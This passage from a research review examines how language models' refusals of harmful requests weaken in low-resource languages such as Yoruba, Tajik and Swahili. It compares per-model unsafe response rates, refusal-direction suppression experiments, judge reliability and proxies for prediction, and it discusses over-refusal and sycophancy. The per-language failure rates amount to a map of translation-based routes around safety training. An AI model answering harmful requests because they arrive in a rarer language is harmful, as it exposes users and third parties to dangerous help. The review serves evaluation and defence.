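| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
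| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

GPT-3.5 lost more than two thirds of its refusals in the African languages, but its unsafe response rate did not rise, so deflections replaced the lost refusals. GPT-4o shows a gradual decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to a collapse, because its refusals almost halved and its unsafe answers more than doubled. Across the 16 models, refusals fell by about 15 points, and deflections account for 14 of those points.

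A model can deflect a request that it understood. The judge's instructions defined deflection as any "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive response", so a polite change of subject counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the English requests, which it surely understood.

### From English to Tajik in one model

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports the largest losses of refusal within a single model. Ivanova took the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues had used to study the refusal direction, machine-translated them into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and gave them to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. English and Yoruba served as reference points.

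| Language | Resource class | First-language speakers | Requests not refused | Separation of harmful from harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 380 million | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 5.1 million | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 47 million | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 1.1 million | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.4 million | 92.0% | 0.065 |

The last column is the silhouette score for the model's activations, where values near 0 mean that the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap. In these five languages, refusals closely track resource class but are barely related to the number of speakers.

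The fourth column, which Ivanova calls compliance, counts every answer that is not a refusal, including off-target answers. In Belarusian, a separate measure found harmful answers to 16% of requests, about two-thirds of the share not refused. The model refused only 8% of the Tajik requests, so if the same proportion held in Tajik, about 61% would have received a harmful answer. The true figure could be lower, since the model probably misunderstands more in Tajik than in Belarusian.

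Belarusian and Thai are both in class 3, although Ivanova describes Belarusian as the lower-resourced of the two. Joshi and colleagues based their classes only on text and labeled data, so the classes don't reflect that Thai has about four times as many native speakers, or that Russian dominates education and the media in Belarus. The shared class fits this model family's behavior reasonably well. Wang and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 21.0% of requests in Thai, close to the larger model's 24.7% in Belarusian.

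Belarusian may also benefit from its similarity to Russian, which uses the same script. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Farsi, but safety behavior still collapsed in Tajik, possibly because Tajik uses Cyrillic and Farsi uses the Arabic script. Testers could check this explanation by writing the same Tajik requests in both scripts, but nobody has done so.

### What remains of the universal refusal direction

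Wang and colleagues had found that a refusal direction from any language in which a model refuses reliably also controls refusals in other languages. Ivanova asked whether this extends to languages in which the model rarely refuses. Suppressing a direction can't raise non-refusals much in Tajik, where they already stand at 92%, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

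Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Suppressing the English refusal direction eliminated 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik, so the few refusals in these languages do depend on a mechanism shared with English. Strengthening the direction reduced non-refusals from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful requests rarely cause it to. The added refusals do not show that the model detected the harm, because strengthening the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests.

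Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik were much weaker. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on refusals in English, and the Tajik direction had none in Tajik. Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages do not reliably control refusals in any language. However, suppressing the Tajik direction raised non-refusals from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, so that direction must contain part of the shared signal.

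The method may also have disadvantaged Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova measured every direction at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. If Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues in using only harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, the Tajik direction is based on very few requests, which alone would make it noisy.

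A narrower version of the universality claim still holds. The same mechanism seems to produce refusals in all of these languages, even those where harmful requests rarely activate it.

### A sharp change among 18 languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) covered more languages with less detail on each. They machine-translated 385 harmful English requests into 17 languages, sorted those languages and English into four resource tiers, and tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They translated the answers back into English and counted an attack as successful if a classifier did not label the answer a refusal.

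With plain translations, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of requests in the first tier and over 70% in the third and fourth. Its average failure rate in the fourth tier was just under 80%. The rate was 97% to 100% in Yoruba, Zulu and Scottish Gaelic, so it must have averaged about 50% in the tier's other two languages, Guaraní and Javanese. Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, had an average failure rate of only about 35% in the same tier.

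The Yoruba results agree fairly well with earlier ones. Ifebi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 75% of Yoruba requests, and Wang and colleagues found 74%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 100% and 83%. The two teams used overlapping but different sets of requests, and both saw refusals largely disappear in Yoruba.

Ifebi and colleagues also report that behavior changes sharply between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Their count combines plain translations with three kinds of altered requests, so it doesn't measure the change for plain translations alone. Results also vary widely within the third tier. Llama failed to refuse only 15% of plain Hindi requests, not much more than in the first tier, while the other two models failed to refuse 95% and 96% in Swahili. A tester who sampled only Hindi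 from this tier would have missed the collapse in Swahili.

### Harm that does not trigger a refusal

Ifebi and colleagues explain the collapse with a simple threshold. If h is the model's activation for a request and r is the refusal direction, the model refuses when

r · h > τ

The left side measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction, and τ is the level it must exceed for the model to refuse. A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it because the signal along r is too weak.

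A threshold can turn a gradual loss of signal into a sudden loss of refusals. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the signals for harmful requests in each language follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Average signal | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 99% |
| 1.3 | 93% |
| 1.1 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.7 | 7% |

The first step down raises the unsafe response rate by 6 points and the third raises it by 38, although the signal weakens by the same amount each time. If real models work this way, low unsafe response rates in well-resourced languages are weak evidence of how close the next language is to the threshold.

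Ifebi and colleagues tested whether models represent harm by training simple classifiers, called probes, to separate harmful from harmless requests using only a model's activations. In the first three tiers, the probes had an AUC of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. In Yoruba and Zulu, their accuracy approached chance in the later layers. The team concludes that in the third tier the models mostly represent the harm but the signal falls short of the threshold, and that in the least-resourced languages the representation itself breaks down.

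There are two reasons to treat this account as provisional. First, the team trained a separate probe for each language on pairs of requests that differ in a few words, so a probe could succeed by detecting those words even if the model did not represent harm. Second, languages with a stronger harm signal had a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya but a stronger one in Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of the mechanism as common to all three models.

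*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* measured the weakening signal directly. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful questions in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, which native speakers corrected after machine translation. The researchers calculated a refusal direction for each language and compared it with the English one:

retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

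A value of 100% would mean harmful requests in the language push the model toward refusal as strongly as English ones do. A negative value means they push it away from refusal.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10% of the English signal. The paper also describes Mistral answering a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. Mistral had evidently understood the request, so poor comprehension can't explain why it failed to refuse.

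It is less clear how well the retained signal predicts behavior. The average estimated probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in the other three languages, even though Hausa had some of the weakest retained signals. The comparison also lacks a control language other than English in which these models refuse reliably, so it is hard to know how much of the signal refusal requires. Measurements by Ifebi and colleagues suggest that a close match to the English signal may not be necessary. In their models, the activations that encode harm in Spanish, Chinese, German and French lay 40 to 65 degrees away from the English ones, and the models still refused most requests.

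The threshold account is plausible for languages that a model understands but rarely refuses in, such as Swahili for Mistral. Ivanova's strengthening experiment is the best evidence for it, because Ivanova changed the signal and observed the result. The other measurements are correlations, and badly fragmented text may distort them, especially in Amharic.

### Current models in seven African languages

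Ivanova, Ifebi and colleagues, and the LoDNA researchers all tested open models with at most 14 billion parameters. *TukaBench* includes much stronger models. The next table gives the unsafe response rates for its simplest prompts, which are 100 harmful English requests machine-translated into each language and then corrected by translators.

| Language | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
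|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Swahili | 0% | 1% | 8% | 11% |
| Amharic | 2% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Hausa | 4% | 3% | 14% | 34% |
| Xhosa | 1% | 10% | 27% | 33% |
| Igbo | 3% | 7% | 22% | 34% |
| Chichewa | 2% | 3% | 14% | 47% |
| Yoruba | 8% | 7% | 30% | 58% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as safe as GPT-5.2 in English, but its unsafe response rate was over seven times as high in Yoruba. A tester could not have predicted this from the English results. The contrast with Claude Opus 4.8, from the same developer, also shows that testers can't extrapolate from a company's strongest model to its smaller ones.

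The overall averages for GPT-5.2, 5.8% in English and 9.3% in African languages, are higher because they include two further sets of prompts set in African contexts. These prompts were also harder in English, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1% on the original requests to 7% on versions adapted to African settings and 9% on newly written ones. Akinode and colleagues had also removed new prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which puts that model at a disadvantage. The prompts therefore account for most of the rise from 1% to 9%, and the difference between languages is smaller.

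The judge is a bigger concern. In six of the languages, three native speakers labeled five models' answers to the same 50 prompts, and Akinode and colleagues compared their majority label with the judge's.

| Language | Agreement between GPT-4.1 and native speakers |
|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |

Newer judges did only slightly better. Average agreement was 65% for GPT-4.1, 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5. The native speakers often disagreed with each other too. In Amharic, all three chose different labels for 14% of the answers.

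These errors probably make some models look safer than they are. Native speakers labeled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers unsafe, while the judge labeled 9.3% unsafe across the full dataset. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but the judge labeled no more than about 13% of GPT-5.2's answers in these languages unsafe in any of the three sets of prompts. Nobody labeled the English answers by hand, so the judge may have missed unsafe answers in English too.

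Native speakers checked five models, but not Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge rated Haiku as helping with 58 of 100 harmful requests in Yoruba but only 39 of 100 similar harmless ones, and as deflecting 46 of the harmless ones. This is odd, because a model that struggles to understand Yoruba should struggle with both kinds of request. Some of the 58 answers may therefore have been less harmful than the judge rated them, although judge error alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in refusals.

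### Inconsistency in Indian and West African languages

*IndicSafe* tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages and found that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label in all 12. This low figure is often relevant to claims about collapse, but requiring all 12 labels to match is very strict. If a prompt independently had an 84% chance of receiving its usual label in each language, it would receive that label in all 12 only about 12% of the time. The labels were safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, so a prompt that a model refused in Hindi and answered harmlessly in Odia also counted as inconsistent.

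*IndicSafe* is good evidence of unstable behavior, but not of a collapse in any one language. Differences between models were much larger than the typical difference between languages. Grok-3 gave unsafe answers to 1% of prompts and Qwen 1.5 to 50%, while each model's share of safe answers had a standard deviation of 4 to 14 percentage points across languages. Some of the inconsistency came from models refusing harmless prompts, which made up a quarter of the total. Mistral 7B refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.64).

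A smaller study, *Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to showing a collapse in safety behavior. It tested three open models on 280 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. Half the prompts came from an adversarial collection.

| Language | Refused | Unsafe | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
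| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The last column holds as large a share of answers in English as in the other languages, although Shukla and colleagues attribute its many answers to a breakdown outside English. In Gujarati and Kannada, unsafe answers replace almost half of the refusals seen in English. Llama 3 8B accounts for much of this change. Its unsafe response rate was above 45% in both languages, so the other two models can have averaged only about 10%. The team's contrast with high refusal rates in French, German and Spanish is weak evidence, because those figures come from another study with different models and prompts.

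Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about 2 million speakers and is absent from nearly all other tests. With 14 prompts per language, the 95% interval for Igala is roughly 13% to 65%. The English prompts were blunt requests, while the others presented the same harms as history, folklore or fiction, so the drop could come from the framing rather than the language. Faruna also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, which would miss a refusal written in Igala. The ranking of the languages differs from that in *TukaBench*, where native speakers found more refusals in Hausa than in Yoruba or Igbo. The study is a reason to test Igala properly, but it does not establish that safety behavior collapses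 in that language.

### Higher costs and weaker protection

Safety training makes models less helpful with innocent questions that sound dangerous. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) found that even speakers of poorly protected languages often get less help with such questions.

One study compared four open models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with versions of the same models that lacked safety behavior. In each of six languages, a judge saw both versions' answers to harmless but sensitive questions and chose the more helpful one. The study measured the helpfulness lost to safety behavior in each language as the share of comparisons that the version without it won. It measured the benefit as how much lower the normal model's unsafe response rate on MultiJail was than the other version's.

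In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the safety behavior usually reduced helpfulness more than it did in English, and in most cases its benefit was also smaller. Unnecessary refusals explain only part of the lost helpfulness. On two of the three sets of questions, the models refused about equally often with and without the safety behavior, but their answers were less detailed and less practical with it.

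Qwen3 32B was the exception, with its highest cost in English, at 57%, compared with 44% in Arabic and 45% in Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety behavior that often fails to activate outside English. To check this explanation, they trained a smaller Qwen3 model once with English safety data and once without. The cost was 58% in English and averaged 42% in four other languages. Helpful answers to sensitive questions in an untested language could therefore come from a well-adjusted model or from one whose safety training has no effect in that language.

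None of the five languages is as poorly resourced as Yoruba or Tajik, so these results are evidence of uneven protection rather than collapse. They also show that the average user of a language can get less helpful responses without much gain in safety.

### Swahili

Swahili appears in more of these studies than almost any other low-resource language, and its results range from among the safest to among the least safe.

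| Source | Model | Measure | Swahili | Another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT (2023) | Unsafe | 8% | Bengali 28% |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Unsafe | 56% | Bengali 27% |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Not refused | 96% | Yoruba 75% |
| Akinode and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Unsafe | 11% | Yoruba 58% |
| Akinode and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Unsafe | 0% | Yoruba 8% |

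Part of the disagreement comes from how the results were measured. The two results for Qwen2.5 7B differ by 40 points, and one of them counts every answer that is not a refusal, probably including some that did not address the prompt. The prompts also differed, so the difference in measurement may not explain the whole gap.

The choice of comparison languages also matters, because a language can be the safest in one sample and the least safe in another without any change in the model's behavior. Swahili is the best-resourced African language in *TukaBench*, and native speakers found the most refusals in it, 62% across five models. In *Minionese*, it shares a tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi, which have much more text.

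But models do differ in which languages are less safe. Yoruba was safer than Swahili for Qwen2.5 7B and much less safe for Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers choose different training texts, and a model that has learned more Swahili than Yoruba, or had more safety training in it, could easily be much less safe in Yoruba. Evidence about models' internals also conflicts. The LoDNA paper found that Llama retained far more of the refusal signal in Swahili than in the other three languages, while Ifebi and colleagues found an unusually weak signal in Swahili in all three of their models, including Llama.

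The safety ranking of languages therefore does not transfer reliably from one model to another. If GPT-5.2 is safe in Swahili, a tester has little reason to expect the same of a small open model, and a poor result in a small model is equally weak evidence about GPT-5.2.

### Collapse and the small gaps in leading models

Small open models, machine translation and unreliable judges weaken the evidence for collapse, but none of them accounts for all of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, failed on prompts that translators had corrected. When native speakers replaced the judge in *TukaBench*, they labeled an average of 48% of the Hausa answers unsafe across five models. The weaknesses do affect the exact rates, most of all in Bashkir. Ivanova, who checked those translations, knew Russian and Turkish but not Bashkir, and a garbled request would tend to produce an off-target answer, which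 counts as a failure to refuse.

Lee and colleagues found almost no gap between high- and low-resource languages in most leading models, which is compatible with the results above. GPT-5.2, the only model in both studies, showed little difference between languages in either. Its gap was −0.2 points on MultiJail, and on the translated requests in *TukaBench* its unsafe response rate was 1% in English and averaged 3% in the seven African languages. Lee and colleagues did not test Claude Haiku 4.5.

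The choice of test languages could hide a collapse. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which all have tens of millions of speakers. If a tester had used Swahili to represent the African languages for Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimate would have been 11%, while the other six average 36%.

Many of the known collapses may eventually disappear in stronger models. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse a quarter of the requests in Belarusian, while *How I Aligned Your Model* reports unsafe response rates below 1% for a newer Qwen model in seven languages, including Belarusian. The prompts and measures differ, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap. A collapse is therefore specific to a particular model in a particular language, and results from older models soon go out of date.

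Leading models have been tested least in the languages with the worst results. *TukaBench* covers only languages with more than 10 million speakers and by design excludes those with extremely few resources. None of these studies tested a leading model in Bashkir, Tajik or Scottish Gaelic. The small gaps on MultiJail support some optimism about languages with about as much text as Swahili, but they are very weak evidence about languages with far less.

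## Predicting safety from capability and tokenizer measurements

Nobody has run safety tests in most of the languages that models can process. But researchers know, or can easily measure, many other things about those languages, such as how much web text exists in them or how well a model reads them. If one of these measurements predicted the unsafe response rate, testers could use it as a proxy in languages without safety results.

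### What a proxy must do

A tester must be able to measure the proxy in a new language without safety data from that language. The proxy must also pass a held-out-language test, in which a predictor fitted to the other tested languages estimates the unsafe response rate in the one left out. The predictor's average error should be clearly smaller than that of guessing the other languages' average rate.

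There are five main candidates.

| Proxy | What the tester needs | Can differ between models |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of web text | Page counts from Common Crawl | No |
| Typological distance (how far the grammar differs from English) | A database of grammatical features | No |
| Benchmark accuracy | A capability test in the language | Yes |
| Cross-lingual alignment (how similar the activations are for a sentence and its English translation) | Translated sentences and access to the model's activations | Yes |
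| Tokenizer fertility (average number of tokens per word) | Sample text and the model's tokenizer | Yes |

A proxy that is the same for every model cannot explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 was so much less safe in Yoruba than GPT-5.2.

Researchers have worked for years on predicting a model's capabilities in untested languages. *Predicting the Performance of Multilingual NLP Models* (Srinivasan, Sitaram and colleagues, 2021) studied two models that each supported about 100 languages, although most test sets covered between 4 and 15. Its predictor used the amount of training text, how common a language's grammatical features were in that text, and two measures of the language's similarity to the one used for fine-tuning. In held-out languages, the average error was about 2 percentage points on a test of logical inference and 10 to 15 points on two word-labeling tasks. Errors were often about half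 as large for languages used to fit the predictor.

The 2-point error is less impressive because scores on the inference test varied little between languages, so guessing the average also gave a small error. A small average error can also be misleading when predicting unsafe response rates. If a model's rate is 1% in 18 languages and 40% in two, a predictor that always gives 1% has an average error of only 3.9 points but misses the two languages with high rates.

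### Multilingual GSM-Symbolic

Mathematics is a good subject for studying prediction because a problem has the same answer in every language. Enevoldsen and colleagues turned 100 grade-school word problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They produced the templates in 15 languages, including English, Chinese, Hindi, Icelandic and Marathi, and native speakers checked the translations. Each template has 20 versions, so every language has 2,000 matching problems. The researchers gave these problems to open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from nine model families.

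They analyzed the results with a mixed model, which combines fixed effects for measured features with random effects for whatever those features leave unexplained:

ln[ p / (1 − p) ] = features + u(template) + u(family) + u(model) + u(language) + u(model, language)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a problem. The features include the amount of web text in the language, its typological distance from English, the model's size, and whether the model reasons step by step before answering. The last random effect captures how much better or worse a model does in a language than its general ability and the language's general difficulty would suggest. (The full equation also has a term for each model's reasoning setting.)

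Model size had the largest effect, at 1.77 log-odds per standard deviation, followed by the amount of web text at 0.77 and typological distance at −0.25. Turning on step-by-step reasoning added 0.67 log-odds. One standard deviation of web text is about a sevenfold difference in the number of pages, so if a typical model solves 80% of the problems in one language, it should solve about 65% in a similar language with a seventh of the pages.

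Web text mattered less for larger models: its fitted effect fell from 0.77 for a model with about 7 billion parameters to about 0.3 for one with 72 billion. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute a quarter to a third of this drop to strong models reaching the top of the scale, and the rest seems to be real. The relationship between web text and capability in small models may therefore greatly overstate the differences between languages in a frontier model.

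In the held-out-language test, the predictor used a model's results in 14 languages and the features of the fifteenth. The team also tried adding a few templates from the fifteenth language. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Templates from the new language | One model's accuracy | Average accuracy of all models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
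| 5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Using a model's average across the other languages as the guess gives an error of about 10 points, so an error of 6.0 points is an improvement. Using one or two templates makes the prediction worse than using none, probably because a template's difficulty varies a lot between languages. Ten templates, or 200 problems, reduce the error by almost a third.

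Some individual predictions were far off. The predicted English score for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, was about 75%, based on its size and the language's features. It scored 23%, even though it averaged 58% in the other languages. Several large models also did much worse than predicted in Estonian.

### Predicting one model's results

The language features explained 92% of the variation between languages but only 23% of the model-by-language variation. This means they predict very well which languages are harder for most models, but are poor at predicting where a single model will do unexpectedly well or badly. In other versions of the analysis, the 23% figure was even lower, at 16% to 20%.

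The second figure matters most to a developer who wants to certify one model, because users get that model's behavior and not the average of 46. After accounting for the features, the remaining standard deviation is 0.25 log-odds between languages and 0.58 between combinations of model and language. For one model in a new language, the two combine to

√(0.25² + 0.58²) ≈ 0.63

More than four-fifths of this remaining variance comes from the combination of model and language. If the predicted accuracy is 80%, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 54% and 93%.

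If unsafe response rates were as predictable as mathematics scores, a predicted rate of 4% would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%, even ignoring uncertainty in the fitted effects. This range is much narrower than the 0.4% to 29% in the earlier example with 12 languages and no proxy, but it is too wide to certify that a model's unsafe response rate is below 5%.

Safety is probably harder to predict than mathematical performance, because developers choose the languages for safety training, and those choices may not follow the amount of web text. Grok models were least safe in English, the language with the most text, while GPT models tended to show the opposite pattern. A single trend fitted across both families would therefore be wrong for at least one.

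Benchmark accuracy has the advantage of being specific to the model, but someone has to produce the test in each language. Enevoldsen and colleagues compared a machine-translated Icelandic version of a benchmark with one that native speakers had corrected, and the average scores were not equivalent to within one point. A capability test may therefore need much of the human work that a safety test does.

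### Tokenizer fertility

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the fragments a language model processes. It learns common fragments from a sample of text, so it usually keeps frequent English words whole and breaks words in rarer languages into many pieces, sometimes single bytes. A tester can measure fertility, the average number of tokens per word, in seconds without running the model. A model could plausibly be worse at recognizing harm in a heavily fragmented request.

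Fertility is hard to separate from other properties of a language. In the mathematics study, its correlation with typological distance was 0.8. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore used relative fertility, the difference between a model's fertility in a language and the average across all models in that language. Relative fertility had no clear effect on accuracy (−0.04 log-odds per standard deviation, p = 0.19). Fertility may still help distinguish hard languages from easy ones, but it did not help predict which models would do badly in a given language, as a model-specific proxy should.

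Experiments give better evidence about cause and effect. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained small language models that differed only in their tokenizers and measured how well each predicted text. Within a language from the training data, higher fertility tended to go with worse predictions (median correlation 0.39). Across 215 languages, 184 of them absent from training, tokenizers with higher average fertility instead went with better predictions (correlation 0.57).

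Meister suggests that a tokenizer specialized in the trained languages splits unfamiliar text into tiny pieces, and the model makes cautious guesses about them. A broader tokenizer produces longer pieces, which the model mistakes for text in a language it knows. If so, fertility is least reliable in the languages where testers would most like to use it.

Predictors built from several tokenizer measurements can also misrank the best tokenizers. One predictor ranked Llama 3's tokenizer first out of 40 for predicting text similar to the training data, but it came 21st. The predicted value was still within the expected margin of error because the leading tokenizers were close together. Meister recommends such predictors for screening out bad options rather than for choosing between good ones. None of these experiments measured safety.

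*IndicSafe* reports a simpler check. It ran 5,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages through two tokenizers and found no unknown tokens, which stand in for characters a tokenizer can't represent. It concluded that missing script coverage was unlikely to explain the inconsistent safety results. However, the tokenizers came from IndicBERT and XLM-R, not from the ten models it tested. Many current tokenizers can also fall back on bytes, so they can represent any character and still split a word into many tokens. The check therefore doesn't rule out an effect of fertility.

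Fertility can also distort a safety score without affecting safety. *IndicSafe* limited each answer to 200 tokens, which is about 130 words at 1.5 tokens per word but only 25 words at eight. Its "ambiguous" label covered incomplete answers, and five of the ten highest rates of ambiguous answers were in Odia. The token limit may have cut off some of those answers.

### The sycophancy study

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* makes the strongest claim for fertility. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. The study covers six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, 38 languages and 33 topics, four of which concern safety, such as illegal activities. The models did not write answers. For each prompt x, the researchers supplied one answer that agreed with the user and one that did not, and calculated a score for each:

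S(x, y) = (1/N) Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The score is the average log-probability of the N tokens in answer y. The paper counts a model as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing answer scores higher, and the table gives the percentage of prompts where this happened. The "zero-shot" group contains Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which the paper describes as almost absent from standard training data for following instructions.

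| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The paper says that fertility mediates this effect, meaning that scarce text leads to fragmented words and fragmented words lead to sycophancy. To test this, an analyst would need to estimate the effect of fertility among languages with similar resources, for example with

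sycophancy rate = a + b · resources + c · fertility

If c were close to zero, fertility would add little to what the amount of text already predicts. The paper reports only rank correlations between fertility and sycophancy, which are strong for general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen. Its regression includes resource tier, language family and script but not fertility, so it does not test the mediation the paper proposes. Scarce text could cause both fragmented words and weak safety training, which would produce the same correlation even if fragmentation did no harm.

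Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are exceptions, with sycophancy rates that do not follow fertility closely and are about the same in low-resource and high-resource languages. The paper attributes this to their tokenizers, which handle Indian scripts efficiently, and calls it causal evidence. But the paper also reports that these models had specialized training for the languages concerned, which could explain the result equally well. An experiment like Meister's, with the same training data and different tokenizers, could separate the two explanations.

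The definition of fertility adds to the problem. The researchers counted tokens per word and treated any text between spaces as a word. Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five languages in the zero-shot group, normally have no spaces between words, so a "word" can be a whole phrase and fertility will be very high for any tokenizer.

The regression is also weak evidence for prediction. Adding family and script raised the share of variation explained from 32–72% to 61–91%, depending on the model. But the 38 languages use 18 scripts, and 13 of those scripts each appear in only one language. If each script has its own term, the regression fits those 13 languages perfectly whether or not script matters. Only a test on held-out languages could show whether script predicts anything, and the paper does not include one.

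The rise in sycophancy may partly reflect poor comprehension. A model that understood neither answer would choose more or less at random and seem sycophantic about half the time, and several of the zero-shot rates are close to that. This would also explain why the increase was about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones. Random choice can't explain every result, because some models preferred the agreeing answer on safety topics more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. But the agreeing answers in the paper's examples repeat much of the user's wording, which could make them more probable even for a model that understands little.

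### Grammar and shared representations

Grammatical features can predict how much training in one language helps in another. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (Harmsen, Garst and colleagues, 2026) used an existing table of these effects for 24 languages, which had taken hundreds of training runs to produce. It fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the effects from 387 grammatical features. With one language held out, the correlation between predicted and measured transfer was 0.71. A similar predictor that used script, family, region and resources instead of grammar reached 0.62, but with only 24 languages the difference could be due to chance.

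When the predictor was trained on neither language of a pair, the correlation fell to about 0.41, which means it explained about 17% of the variation. With only one language held out, the training data still include the other in many pairs, so the predictor can learn how much that language generally helps others or benefits from them. Harmsen and colleagues therefore describe their model as better at filling gaps in a table than at predicting new languages. Their choice of settings also inflated the main result, since the correlation was 0.58 instead of 0.71 when they chose the settings using only the training languages in each round.

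Alignment between languages inside the model is a more promising proxy. It is specific to the model, and it is close to the shared representations that seem to let refusals carry over. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, compared 27 ways to measure it in 44 languages. One of the best was average neuron-wise correlation:

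ANC = (1/d) Σⱼ corr(Sⱼ, Tⱼ)

Sⱼ holds the values at position j of the model's activations for a set of English sentences, Tⱼ holds the corresponding values for their translations, and d is the number of positions. A high ANC means the same parts of the model respond to the same meanings in both languages.

For each of six models, the best of 27 measures had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.97 with accuracy on a reading comprehension test. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best measure for each model after seeing the results and did not use it to predict accuracy in held-out languages. A measure based only on the tokenizer was usually much weaker, but testers can use it for closed models whose activations they can't see.

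Al Ali and colleagues did not test safety either, and good alignment may not be enough to ensure it. In the refusal-direction experiments, Llama's activations separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with far more harmful requests in Yoruba.

### From understanding to refusing

All these proxies can at best predict how well a model handles a language. To get from there to safety, it helps to split the unsafe response rate into two parts:

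unsafe response rate = u · (1 − s)

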